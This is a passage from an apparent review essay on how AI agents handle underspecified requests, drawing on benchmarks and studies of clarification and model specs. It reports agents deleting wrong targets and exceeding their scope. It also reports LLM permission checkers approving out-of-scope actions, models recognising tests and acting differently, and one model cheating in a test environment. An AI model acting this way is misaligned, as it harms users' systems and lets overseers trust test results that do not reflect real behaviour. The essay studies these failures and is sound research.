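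Pu and colleagues measured recovery directly by giving agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that knew the original request and answered only questions about the deleted parts. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original version in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the reduced versions on its own and 78% with the simulated user. The answers helped a lot but did not restore full performance, so the assumption of complete recovery looks too optimistic. The size of the initial drop is less informative, because Pu and colleagues deliberately filled half of this set with reduced versions that agents had always failed in trials.

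Pu and colleagues' results for constraints are very different from the AM-Bench estimate. When the deleted information included a constraint, access to the user raised Opus 4.5's score from 36.7% to 77.5%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two define constraints. Pu and colleagues include thresholds and selection rules that an agent needs to get the right answer, such as what makes someone a "top" customer. The constraints in AM-Bench are mostly restrictions that an agent can ignore and still finish the task. Agents therefore have more reason to ask about a missing threshold than about a missing prohibition.

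### Detecting wrong targets and excessive scope

Ji and colleagues designed UnderSpecBench around operations work, where a wrong guess does more harm than an unfinished task. Its 69 families of tasks include deleting stale branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Each family draws on a documented accident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction per family by hand and produced the others by substituting phrases along three axes:

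- **Intent**, at four levels, is how clearly the instruction states the action.
- **Target**, at four levels, is how precisely it identifies the object, from a unique name down to "the old one".
- **Blast radius**, at two levels, is how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The instruction places the work either on a contained system or on a shared or production system.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Intent corresponds roughly to the goal in AM-Bench, and target to context. Blast radius is different because raising it increases the stated stakes without removing anything the agent needs to know. Ji and colleagues changed only the wording of the instruction, so their comparisons isolate the effect of wording better than those in AM-Bench, where tool descriptions also changed.

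For each task, the scoring program has a list of the objects the agent should change and a list of everything it must leave alone. It compares the files and services before and after the run and checks the record of commands. The agent has hit a wrong target if it changed an object it was not meant to change. It has exceeded its scope, which can happen in the same run, if it entered an area it had no authority over or used a broader or more destructive command than the task needed. For the engineer's request, deleting `billing_2019` would be a wrong target. Deleting `billing_v2` with a command that also erased its backups could exceed the scope even though the target was right.

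A program, not a language model, decides whether an action did damage, so another team could reproduce the scores exactly. But each task has a single correct action, and Ji and colleagues accept that the program may occasionally count a defensible alternative as a violation.

### The base of the violation rate

The abstract of the paper states that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary. The introduction gives the same range for "acted runs", meaning runs in which the agent did something the program could score as right or wrong. The detailed results show that the introduction is correct:

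| Harness and model | Runs in which the agent acted | Violations, as a share of all runs | Violations, as a share of acted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex 5.1 mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex 5.1 mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

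Over all runs, the violation rate is 27.0% to 46.3%. Counting all runs rather than only those in which the agent acted changes how the systems compare, as well as the overall figure. DeepSeek V4 has one of the lowest violation rates when it acts, but it acts so often that it causes the most violations overall. Someone deciding whether to let an agent operate freely on a server needs the rate over all runs. The rate over runs in which the agent acted is more useful for judging how well it chooses its actions.

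Both rates also average over instructions of very different quality, so they depend on how many vague prompts Ji and colleagues included. It is more informative to compare results by how clearly the instruction identified its target. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe and correct, and 9.6% hit a wrong target. With the vaguest references, those figures were 8.6% and 75.1%. Agents acted less often as the target became less clear, in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%, but this drop was small compared with the rise in wrong targets.

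Unclear intent did less harm. As the wording went from clearest to vaguest, safe results fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which the agent acted. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can often work out a loosely worded action if it knows exactly which object the user means.

### The weak effect of danger cues

Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Among runs in which agents acted, the share that were safe also hardly changed, at 42.4% in the contained setting and 43.0% in the riskier one.

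This alone does not prove that the agents were reckless. Someone who clearly asks for a change to a production system usually wants it made, and the averages mix clear instructions with vague ones. An agent should become more cautious when the potential loss is serious and the target is unclear. Comparing danger cues at the vaguest target level would test more directly whether the agents did so. The blast-radius axis also has only two levels, so it is a weaker manipulation than the others. But if agents had become much more cautious in the unclear cases, the overall action rate should have fallen by more than 1.5 points.

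The kind of system mattered much more than the warning in the instruction. Agents exceeded their scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and in 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% in the other seven areas. In the first two areas, a setting often affects several services at once, so an edit that looks local can change the behaviour of the whole system.

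### Confirmation prompts

Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation for every agent action, and Huang and colleagues bypassed approvals in Codex. In many workplaces, a person would have had the chance to stop a deletion. Ji and colleagues call their rates a lower bound for autonomous operation, but the differences they list between their experiments and practice, such as human approval and richer information about the organization, would mostly make violations rarer.

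How much rarer out-of-scope actions become depends on the kind of approval. Qu and colleagues compared four harnesses and found out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which they describe as asking before it continues, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in the other three. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went out of scope in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, so its lower rates did not come from doing less. The harnesses differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show that asking first caused the difference.

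A confirmation prompt also helps only if whoever answers it knows the rule. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three products with automatic approval switched on, so that a second language model decided whether to allow risky actions. These checkers approved most of the out-of-scope actions because the requests did not specify where the scope ended. A human who knows the company's rules might do better. But Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and it is not clear from that figure how many of the approvals were careful.

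### Users who cannot answer

An agent in these experiments gets one message and no reply, but real work is more of a conversation. In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share, containing more than 229,000 user prompts, or about 13 per session. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, often to correct it or report a failure. A request that looks too vague on its own may be a normal way to start for someone who expects to supply the details along the way.

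This makes the completion figures in AM-Bench a poor guide to how often real projects fail. If an agent writes the wrong kind of summary, the user will usually point this out soon afterward and the agent will write another. Corrections protect much less against the violations in UnderSpecBench, because a user who objects after the agent has deleted the live database is too late. Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, so the missing information often arrived only after the agent had acted.

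### Rules the agents never received

The compliance scores in AM-Bench partly measure whether an agent happens to avoid something nobody told it to avoid. If an agent receives the same input at a workplace that welcomes validation packets and at one that forbids them, it cannot tell which workplace it is in, as with the two companies whose databases had identical names. An agent that breaks the rule because it lacked this information is not being disobedient.

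It is fair to expect an agent to follow an unstated rule when it can find the evidence for that rule itself. Qu and colleagues asked agents to tidy a folder that held two pieces of rubbish, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials. An agent could have seen what the file was by opening it first, so the failure is evidence about the agent's judgement. Failure in the constraint-missing version of the scheduling task is much weaker evidence, because the request recommends the forbidden material and the tool descriptions give no warning.

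Yang and colleagues checked how often the necessary rule was available to the agent. Nearly all of the out-of-scope actions in their tests broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent's tools had returned. When they added the rules and ran the tasks again, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. They took the rules from the answer key, so the added text was complete and correct, which real instructions often are not. The result is still strong evidence that these agents mostly lacked the rules and were willing to follow them. The full versions in AM-Bench, with 98.7% compliance, support the same conclusion.

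### Findings that hold up

The percentages from these experiments are not real-world accident rates, but the comparisons within each experiment are more reliable. Confirmation was off and users were silent at every level of vagueness, so those conditions cannot explain why safe actions fell from 67.9% to 8.6% as the target became less clear. Naming the exact object therefore very likely prevents errors in real use too. The models Ji and colleagues tested were small or are now dated, and newer ones may guess better when the surroundings contain a clue.

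The finding that missing prohibitions do not stop an agent from finishing also still holds, because it follows from what a prohibition is and does not depend on the suspicious 73-point fall. The engineer's company will often notice when an agent lacks a goal or a file name, because the work comes back wrong or unfinished. But an agent that lacks the rule about backups may delete `billing_v2` a hundred times in rehearsal without any sign of trouble, and the company will discover that the rule was missing only when someone needs the backup.

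## Whether models notice what they have not been told

The engineer's company would discover the missing rule much sooner if the agent noticed that something might be missing. An agent must have a rough idea of its situation, recognize when it has too little information to decide what to do, and then look further or ask. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, on different models and tasks, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

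### Inferring the situation

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models know facts about themselves and their circumstances. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) counts seven components in the dataset. In one, models judge whether a short text comes from an evaluation (a test of the model) or from real use.

Training can teach a model some facts about its situation, such as the name of the company that built it. It cannot teach the model today's date, because training ends before anyone uses the model. The harness has to put the date in the input, or the agent has to run a command that prints it. The system prompt usually states the model's role in a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers. Without a system prompt, the model can only infer its role from what the user writes.

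Later studies focus on whether models can recognize tests, because a safety test is less informative if the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model distinguished evaluations from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even this model did worse than a simple human baseline.

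Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript. AUROCs for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this performance may reflect the format of the transcripts. Chats made up 76% of the evaluations but 56% of the real use, and the rest were agent sessions. Labeling every chat an evaluation and every agent session real use would give an AUROC of 0.60.

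The wording of the question also strongly affected the model's answers. GPT-5.4 labelled more than 89% of transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as evaluations when asked about their origin, but at most 5% of the same transcripts when asked about the motivation behind them.

These figures show what models can do when asked. Models seem to raise the matter less often on their own. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models as controllers of simulated robots, checked the models' written reasoning on hazardous tasks for suspicion that they were being tested. This suspicion appeared in 19% of episodes that took a single reply and in 6% of those in which the model kept acting and seeing the results. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Models rarely remarked that the robot's surroundings were simulated, although the camera images did not look like photographs. The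 percentages are minimums, since a model may recognize a test without writing about it.

Anthropic also looks inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how much these choices changed or in which direction.

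*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence at the top of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it suggests that the newer model can act on a fact about its situation once it is told.

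None of this would help the engineer's agent much. A model can probably recognize many tests by their contrived wording or unusually tidy set-up, and its training data includes plenty of tests and ordinary work. But the input may contain no trace of which server is live, because that is a private fact. The two companies with identically named databases are both real workplaces, so an agent with a perfect test detector would label both as real use and still treat them the same way.

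An agent that correctly believes its work is real can still be wrong about which part of the system it is affecting. The PocketOS agent was doing a real task for a real company, and by its own later account it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Mistaking real use for a test could be even worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly if it believes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

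### Recognizing that information is insufficient

An agent that cannot tell which database is live might still recognize that it lacks this information. The closest well-studied case is question answering, where a model receives a question and some passages of text and can either answer or abstain.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to distinguish wrong answers caused by passages that lack the answer from those caused by models failing to use passages that contain it. They call the context sufficient if the passages support some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can apply it while a system is running. Gemini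 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, and the researchers used it to sort questions from three standard collections. In one collection, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

When the passages did not contain enough information to answer a question, the larger models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, because they had learned some of the answers in training and could guess others, such as those to yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues report that wrong answers tended to outnumber abstentions. If that held for a model that was right on 35% of these questions, it answered more than two-thirds of them.

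Passages also made models abstain less often. Across all questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Some of this decline is appropriate, since many of the passages contained the answer. But a model that abstains less just because it has been given text would be easy to mislead with irrelevant text.

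Models give some correct answers even when the passages are insufficient, and a system that always abstained in those cases would lose them. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the language model's confidence and the sufficiency label. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. Fine-tuning models to write "I don't know" worked less well, because they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

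These models are two years old, and newer ones may be better at judging when to abstain. How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Answering correctly 62% of the time on insufficient evidence is useful in a trivia quiz, but the same accuracy would be disastrous if the model were deciding which databases to delete.

### Misleading passages

Sufficient context can also be false. The stale wiki page that lists `billing_2019` as retired would count as sufficient for the question "which database is retired?", because it supports a plausible answer. An agent that checked only whether it had enough information would delete the live database.

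Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this with three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from two collections, and each question appeared with several sets of passages. In the "missing" version, none of the five passages contained the answer. In the "misleading" version, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a similar wrong one, such as another person's name, and added four passages that did not contain the answer.

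When the prompt told models to abstain if the passages were insufficient, they answered at most 3% of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. In 63% of those answers, or about 26% of all questions with misleading evidence, the model repeated the planted error. Only 3% of those answers were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step first made little difference.

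In a second check, the model answered each question from memory, without any passages, and the system abstained if a confident answer from memory disagreed with the first answer. This cut the answer rate on misleading questions to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers to ordinary questions. The method works only if the model learned the fact in training, so it would not help with a private fact such as the rollback.

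Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading question as a failure, which is rather strict. Nothing in the other passages contradicts the altered one, so a careful human who didn't already know the answer would probably accept it too. The experiment shows that an instruction to abstain protects against missing evidence much better than against false evidence. It is weaker evidence of poor judgement, since the models lacked information, such as a date on the wiki page, that would give them a reason to doubt the passage.

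### Training a boundary between answering and abstaining

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, tried to teach a model the point at which evidence becomes sufficient. They took 2,400 questions that each require combining several facts, and gave every question four versions of its context. Level 0 is unrelated or weakly related text, level 1 has some of the necessary facts, level 2 has just enough, and level 3 adds redundant material. The model should abstain at the first two levels and answer at the others. For each level $i$, they compute a score from the probabilities the model gives to the right answer and to abstaining:

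$$s_i = \log p(\text{answer} \mid x_i) - \log p(\text{abstain} \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the question together with the context at that level. A positive score means that the model favours answering. One part of the training penalty applies directly to the step from partial to sufficient evidence:

$$L_{\text{flip}} = \max(0,\ s_1 + m) + \max(0,\ m - s_2)$$

The penalty is zero only when $s_1 \le -m$ and $s_2 \ge m$, so the model has to change its preference by a clear margin when it is given the last necessary fact.

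The trained 3-billion-parameter model first favoured answering at the correct level for 80.7% of questions, compared with 78.1% for an existing method that trains a model to reject uncertain words. On separate unanswerable questions, the new method produced unsupported answers 9.5% of the time and the existing one 10.1%. These differences are small and come from a single model, and the new method was also more likely to reduce the model's confidence when redundant evidence was added.

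A version that learned only from questions with sufficient evidence, as in ordinary training, never abstained at the first two levels. Many models may answer too readily partly because their training rarely rewards them for abstaining. But the training to abstain also relied on someone knowing exactly which facts each question needed. For a request like "clear out the old database", somebody would first have to work out what the agent needs to know.

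### Whether agents ask

An agent that recognizes a gap can still fill it with a guess. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied this in deep-research agents, which search for sources over many steps and write a long report with citations. They began with real questions from three junior researchers, who rewrote their questions when the first answer disappointed them. In 176 pairs, the final question contained something that the first had left out: usually the scope, a technical term or a preference about the answer. The team removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and sorted the agents' responses into three groups. The ranges below cover three benchmarks, for questions with all of these details removed:

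| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Scores for meeting the user's original need fell by 26% to 65%, but the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before. A user could therefore get a well-sourced report on the wrong question. For example, when a question about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery left out the surgery, the agent wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score halved.

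Not every case in the last column is the agents' fault. A general question about the drug is reasonable, and nothing in it indicates that the user meant tonsil surgery. At least one of the agents also could not receive a reply in the same conversation, which made asking the user less useful. Runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs with no sign of awareness in three of four conditions, although the agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the questions were more ambiguous.

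Agents ask much more when they have a tool for it. AM-Bench could only estimate what answers would be worth, but in LHAW, Pu and colleagues supplied the simulated user described earlier and measured the difference. Their 285 reduced requests come from three benchmarks: tool use (MCP-Atlas), office work (TheAgentCompany) and software repair (SWE-Bench Pro). The table shows how often each model asked, and how many percentage points access to the user added to its success rate:

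| Model | Tool use | Office work | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32.0 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32.0 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21.0 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1.0 |

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 gained equally on tool use, but GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and Sonnet 4.5 about 0.8. A language model reviewed the exchanges and judged that, in runs where the model asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions 38% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little 31% of the time. On software repair, Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked questions and gained nothing, so how often a model asks on one kind of task is a poor guide to how often it will ask on another.

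Vague wording can be harder to handle than an omission. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the phrase might let them notice that information was missing. "The old database," for example, seems to identify a specific database, so an agent may never check whether the phrase could refer to another one.

Agents also respond to what they are told about the user's availability. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when its instructions described a user waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. The answers added 25.6 points to its progress score with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. If the questions it asked the executive were the most valuable ones, the 142 additional questions it asked the waiting user added about 9 points, less than half as much per question.

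### Training models to ask useful questions

If later questions tend to be worth less, a model should learn which ones to ask first. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tried this with bug reports. They removed information from the reports and measured which kinds of missing information were associated with failed repairs. Error messages mattered most. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions, rewarding those that were new, specific to the report, answerable by the user and aimed at information that mattered.

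A separate coding agent repaired 22.4% of 250 faults from the reduced reports and 41.6% from the full ones. With answers to CLARITI's questions, it repaired 36.8%, recovering three-quarters of the loss. With answers to GPT-5's questions, it repaired 35.6%, only three faults fewer. CLARITI's clearer advantage was that it asked fewer questions, 3.0 per report compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Without the reward for answerable questions, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions.

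Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure the value of a question more directly. They stop a task at some point and run it onward several times in two ways, once with a particular question and once leaving the agent to continue as it would have. The value of question $z$ at that point $h$ is the difference in expected results:

$$g(h, z) = Q(h, z) - V(h)$$

$Q$ is the expected result if the agent asks, and $V$ is the expected result if it continues without asking. This has the same form as Qiu's measure of the value of a piece of context, with the agent's normal behaviour as the baseline. Suppose two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help choose a flight, so the question has zero value. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice.

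Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to predict $g$ and to ask only when the prediction was positive. With a 4-billion-parameter model, success on a travel-planning test was 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Accuracy at judging whether an instruction needed clarification rose from 77.5% to 84.0%. Most of the other gains were smaller. On one set of requests with missing information, the agent resolved every missing point in only 35% of the requests.

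Both methods relied on simulated users who had the information the agent lacked. For CLARITI, a question counted as answerable if the answer appeared in the full fault report, but a real user might know more than the report contained or have forgotten part of it. Real users could also get bored or be unavailable. In the engineer's case, the person answering might share the agent's mistake about which database is old. Huang, Zhang and colleagues state that effectiveness with real users has not yet been established.

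In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did test real users. They trained an assistant on simulated conversations about images, rewarding it for recovering details they had left out of its instructions. Then 76 people each looked at pictures and tried to reproduce them by describing them to an image generator, while an assistant asked questions for as long as they were willing to answer.

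The trained assistant brought the images closer to the originals than the untrained one did, and it needed 2.8 answers per picture instead of 4.9. Rounds averaged 440 seconds instead of 534, although each question was about 21 words longer. So some of what a model learns from simulated users carries over to people, at least when they can see exactly what they want throughout the task, which someone planning a database migration usually can't.

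The people also behaved differently from the simulated users. M R and colleagues had trained another version on simulated users who lost patience at random, but it had no clear advantage even with impatient simulated users. Real people answered fewer questions when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had already communicated enough.

### When asking pays

The choice between asking and acting comes down to a short calculation. Suppose that acting on the right target is worth 1, acting on the wrong target costs 100, and asking costs 0.1. If the chance of choosing the wrong target is $p$, the expected value of acting now is:

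$$(1-p)\times 1 - p \times 100 = 1 - 101p$$

If the answer is always right, the expected value of asking first is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking is better when

$$0.9 > 1 - 101p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{0.1}{101} \approx 0.1\%$$

If nobody is available to answer, doing nothing is worth 0, and the agent should stop once $p$ exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. The threshold depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. If a mistake were worth only −1, as it might be with a badly written summary, asking would be the better choice only when $p$ exceeded 5%.

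The rule needs a calibrated estimate of $p$, meaning that actions with an estimated 0.1% chance of error go wrong about once in a thousand times. The experiments give little reason to expect this from current agents. Pu and colleagues conclude that agents lack robust ways to recognize when information is missing. Joren and colleagues got better results by adding a sufficiency label, which also implies that the models' own confidence did not capture all the useful information. Confirming with 95% confidence that a group of actions goes wrong less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and none of the studies of asking is nearly that large.

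A rough estimate of the chance of error would be enough for the engineer's request. An agent that noticed two databases matching the description should put that chance at tens of per cent, hundreds of times the threshold. No plausible inconvenience from asking would justify acting as often as agents did on the vaguest references in UnderSpecBench, where they usually chose a wrong target. Precise calibration matters more for routine work, where the agent needs a good reason not to ask.

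### The cost of too many questions

Nearly all actions on a company's server have at least a 0.1% chance of going wrong, so an agent following this rule would ask almost constantly. One objection is that people will start approving requests without reading them. The rule assigns each question a penalty of 0.1 regardless of how many came before, but a needless question also makes people less likely to give the next one proper attention.

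Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 1,000 actions. For 990 of them the chance of a wrong target is 0.2%, and for the other 10 it is 50%. Both are above the threshold. Suppose also that the engineer catches every mistake in the requests they read and none in the others:

| Policy | Expected mistakes | Total loss compared with perfect work |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 7.0 | 705 |
| Ask every time; the engineer reads every request | 0 | 100 |
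| Ask every time; the engineer reads one in ten | 6.3 | 734 |
| Ask only about the 10 risky actions; the engineer reads them all | 2.0 | 201 |

Asking every time is the best policy if the engineer reads every request and the worst if they read only one in ten. Asking only about the ten risky actions is much safer than never asking or asking an inattentive engineer about everything. To do this, the agent has to tell a 50% risk from a 0.2% one, which is far easier than judging whether a risk is above or below 0.1%.

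How quickly people stop reading is uncertain. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't settle this, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Participants in the image study answered about three questions per picture when using the trained assistant, which is too few to show what happens after two hundred questions.

The form of the question probably matters as well, because an engineer can approve "Delete the old database?" without thinking. If the agent checks the connection logs first, it can ask a question that the engineer can't answer with a yes, such as "`billing_2019` took a payment two minutes ago, and `billing_v2` has had no connections since spring. Which one should I delete?"

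## Supplying context by written specification

Someone on the engineer's team could write down which database takes live payments, and the harness could include that sentence in every task, so the company would not have to wait for the agent to ask. Many projects already keep this kind of guidance in a context file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories that have one, but reports a trial in which the files barely helped. How much that result should worry the engineer depends on what the trial measured.

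### Who writes each layer

A coding agent usually works under several layers of written instruction, whose authors know different things:

| Layer | Author | Applies to | What it could supply for the engineer's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour document | The model's developer | Every use of the model | A default, such as asking before an irreversible deletion |
| System prompt | The deployer who builds the product | Every session with the product | Rules for using the deletion tool |
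| Context file | The team that runs the project | Every task in the project | "`billing_2019` takes live payments" |
| Request | The user | One task | "Delete `billing_v2`" |

The model's developer cannot know about the rollback, so even a very long document would leave it out. The developer can only tell the model what to do when a fact like that is missing.

### Defaults for missing facts

Developers around the world now publish behaviour documents, but there is little independent guidance on how to write one, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. OpenAI published the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions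 don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to respect the document's boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which one applies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list its levels as root, system, developer, user and guideline. No instruction in a conversation can override a root-level rule. A user can override a user-level rule by saying so, and even hints from the context can override a guideline. The list has no separate level for a project's context file, but since October 2025 the Model Spec has allowed models to treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side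 effects. That would presumably cover a guide the agent opens itself.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with its predecessor. As he describes it, the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and consider other evidence about what the person wants. This guidance might have helped the PocketOS agent, which did not extend its rule about git commands to a storage volume. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the readings where it can. If people might not endorse their own request on reflection, it should check with them, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed.

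Covering all the readings works for a question with two possible answers, because the model can give both. In the engineer's case it would be a disaster, because the agent would delete both databases. The advice to seek clarification must therefore take priority whenever an action is hard to undo. The October 2025 version, which predates the revision, gave a similar example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025).

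The new version also includes a default that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This is sensible because an agent that mistakes a test for real work is only more careful than it needs to be. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only side effects.

In the opposite direction, the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects moved from root level to user level, so a user can now switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. An instruction like "clear out the old database" is difficult because it seems clear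 when it isn't.

Anthropic calls its own document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the two have moved further apart. When a fact is missing, a document like Anthropic's presumably leaves more to the model's judgement and less to a stated default.

A published default describes the behaviour a developer wants, but models may not follow it. OpenAI publishes tests of how well its models comply with the Model Spec, but the prompts cover only text conversations. It measures agents' behaviour internally, so outsiders must rely on studies such as UnderSpecBench. In that benchmark, OpenAI's Codex 5.1 mini crossed a boundary in more than half of the runs in which it acted. Two months before that model's release, OpenAI had told its models to minimize irreversible actions and stay within an agreed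 scope.

### Shorter system prompts

A deployer's system prompt can be long. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a blog post comparing two releases of Anthropic's coding agent, counts 169 lines of system prompt and 851 lines of tool descriptions. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of this system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

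Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains why the company replaced its system prompt's instruction on code comments. Transcripts of its staff's sessions contained requests in which one layer told the model to leave documentation as appropriate and another told it not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so. The old system prompt told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This was bad advice for very complex code and for users who like long comments, but Anthropic accepted the trade-off because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The replacement begins "Write code that reads like the surrounding code".

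With the new sentence, the model looks at the evidence instead of following a rule based on a guess about what it would find. This works well for comments, because the surrounding code shows the project's commenting style, but badly for anything the surroundings don't show. It works even worse for the two billing databases, because their names suggest the wrong answer.

The 80% cut also removed less information than the figure suggests, because Anthropic moved its instructions for code review and verification into separate files that the agent loads when needed, and deleted tool instructions that repeated the tools' own descriptions. Moreover, coding evaluations usually check whether the code works. Anthropic says it once needed strong rules to prevent disasters such as deleted files, but an evaluation with nothing worth protecting could not show whether the newer models still need those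 rules.

Instructions can also go out of date when the model changes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes sections on approval rules, caution that builds up, and instructions written for earlier models. A team that switches to a new model may therefore have to revise its prompt even if the project hasn't changed.

### How specific to be

Anthropic's earlier guide to context engineering recommends what Anthropic calls the "right altitude", between vague advice that gives the model nothing concrete to act on and brittle logic that tries to dictate its exact behaviour. Here are three versions of an entry in the engineer's context file:

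| | Entry | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague | Be careful with the billing databases and follow our usual process. | The agent doesn't know the usual process or which database needs care. |
| Too rigid | If anyone mentions an old database, delete `billing_v2`. | The rule gives the wrong answer as soon as someone means a different database. |
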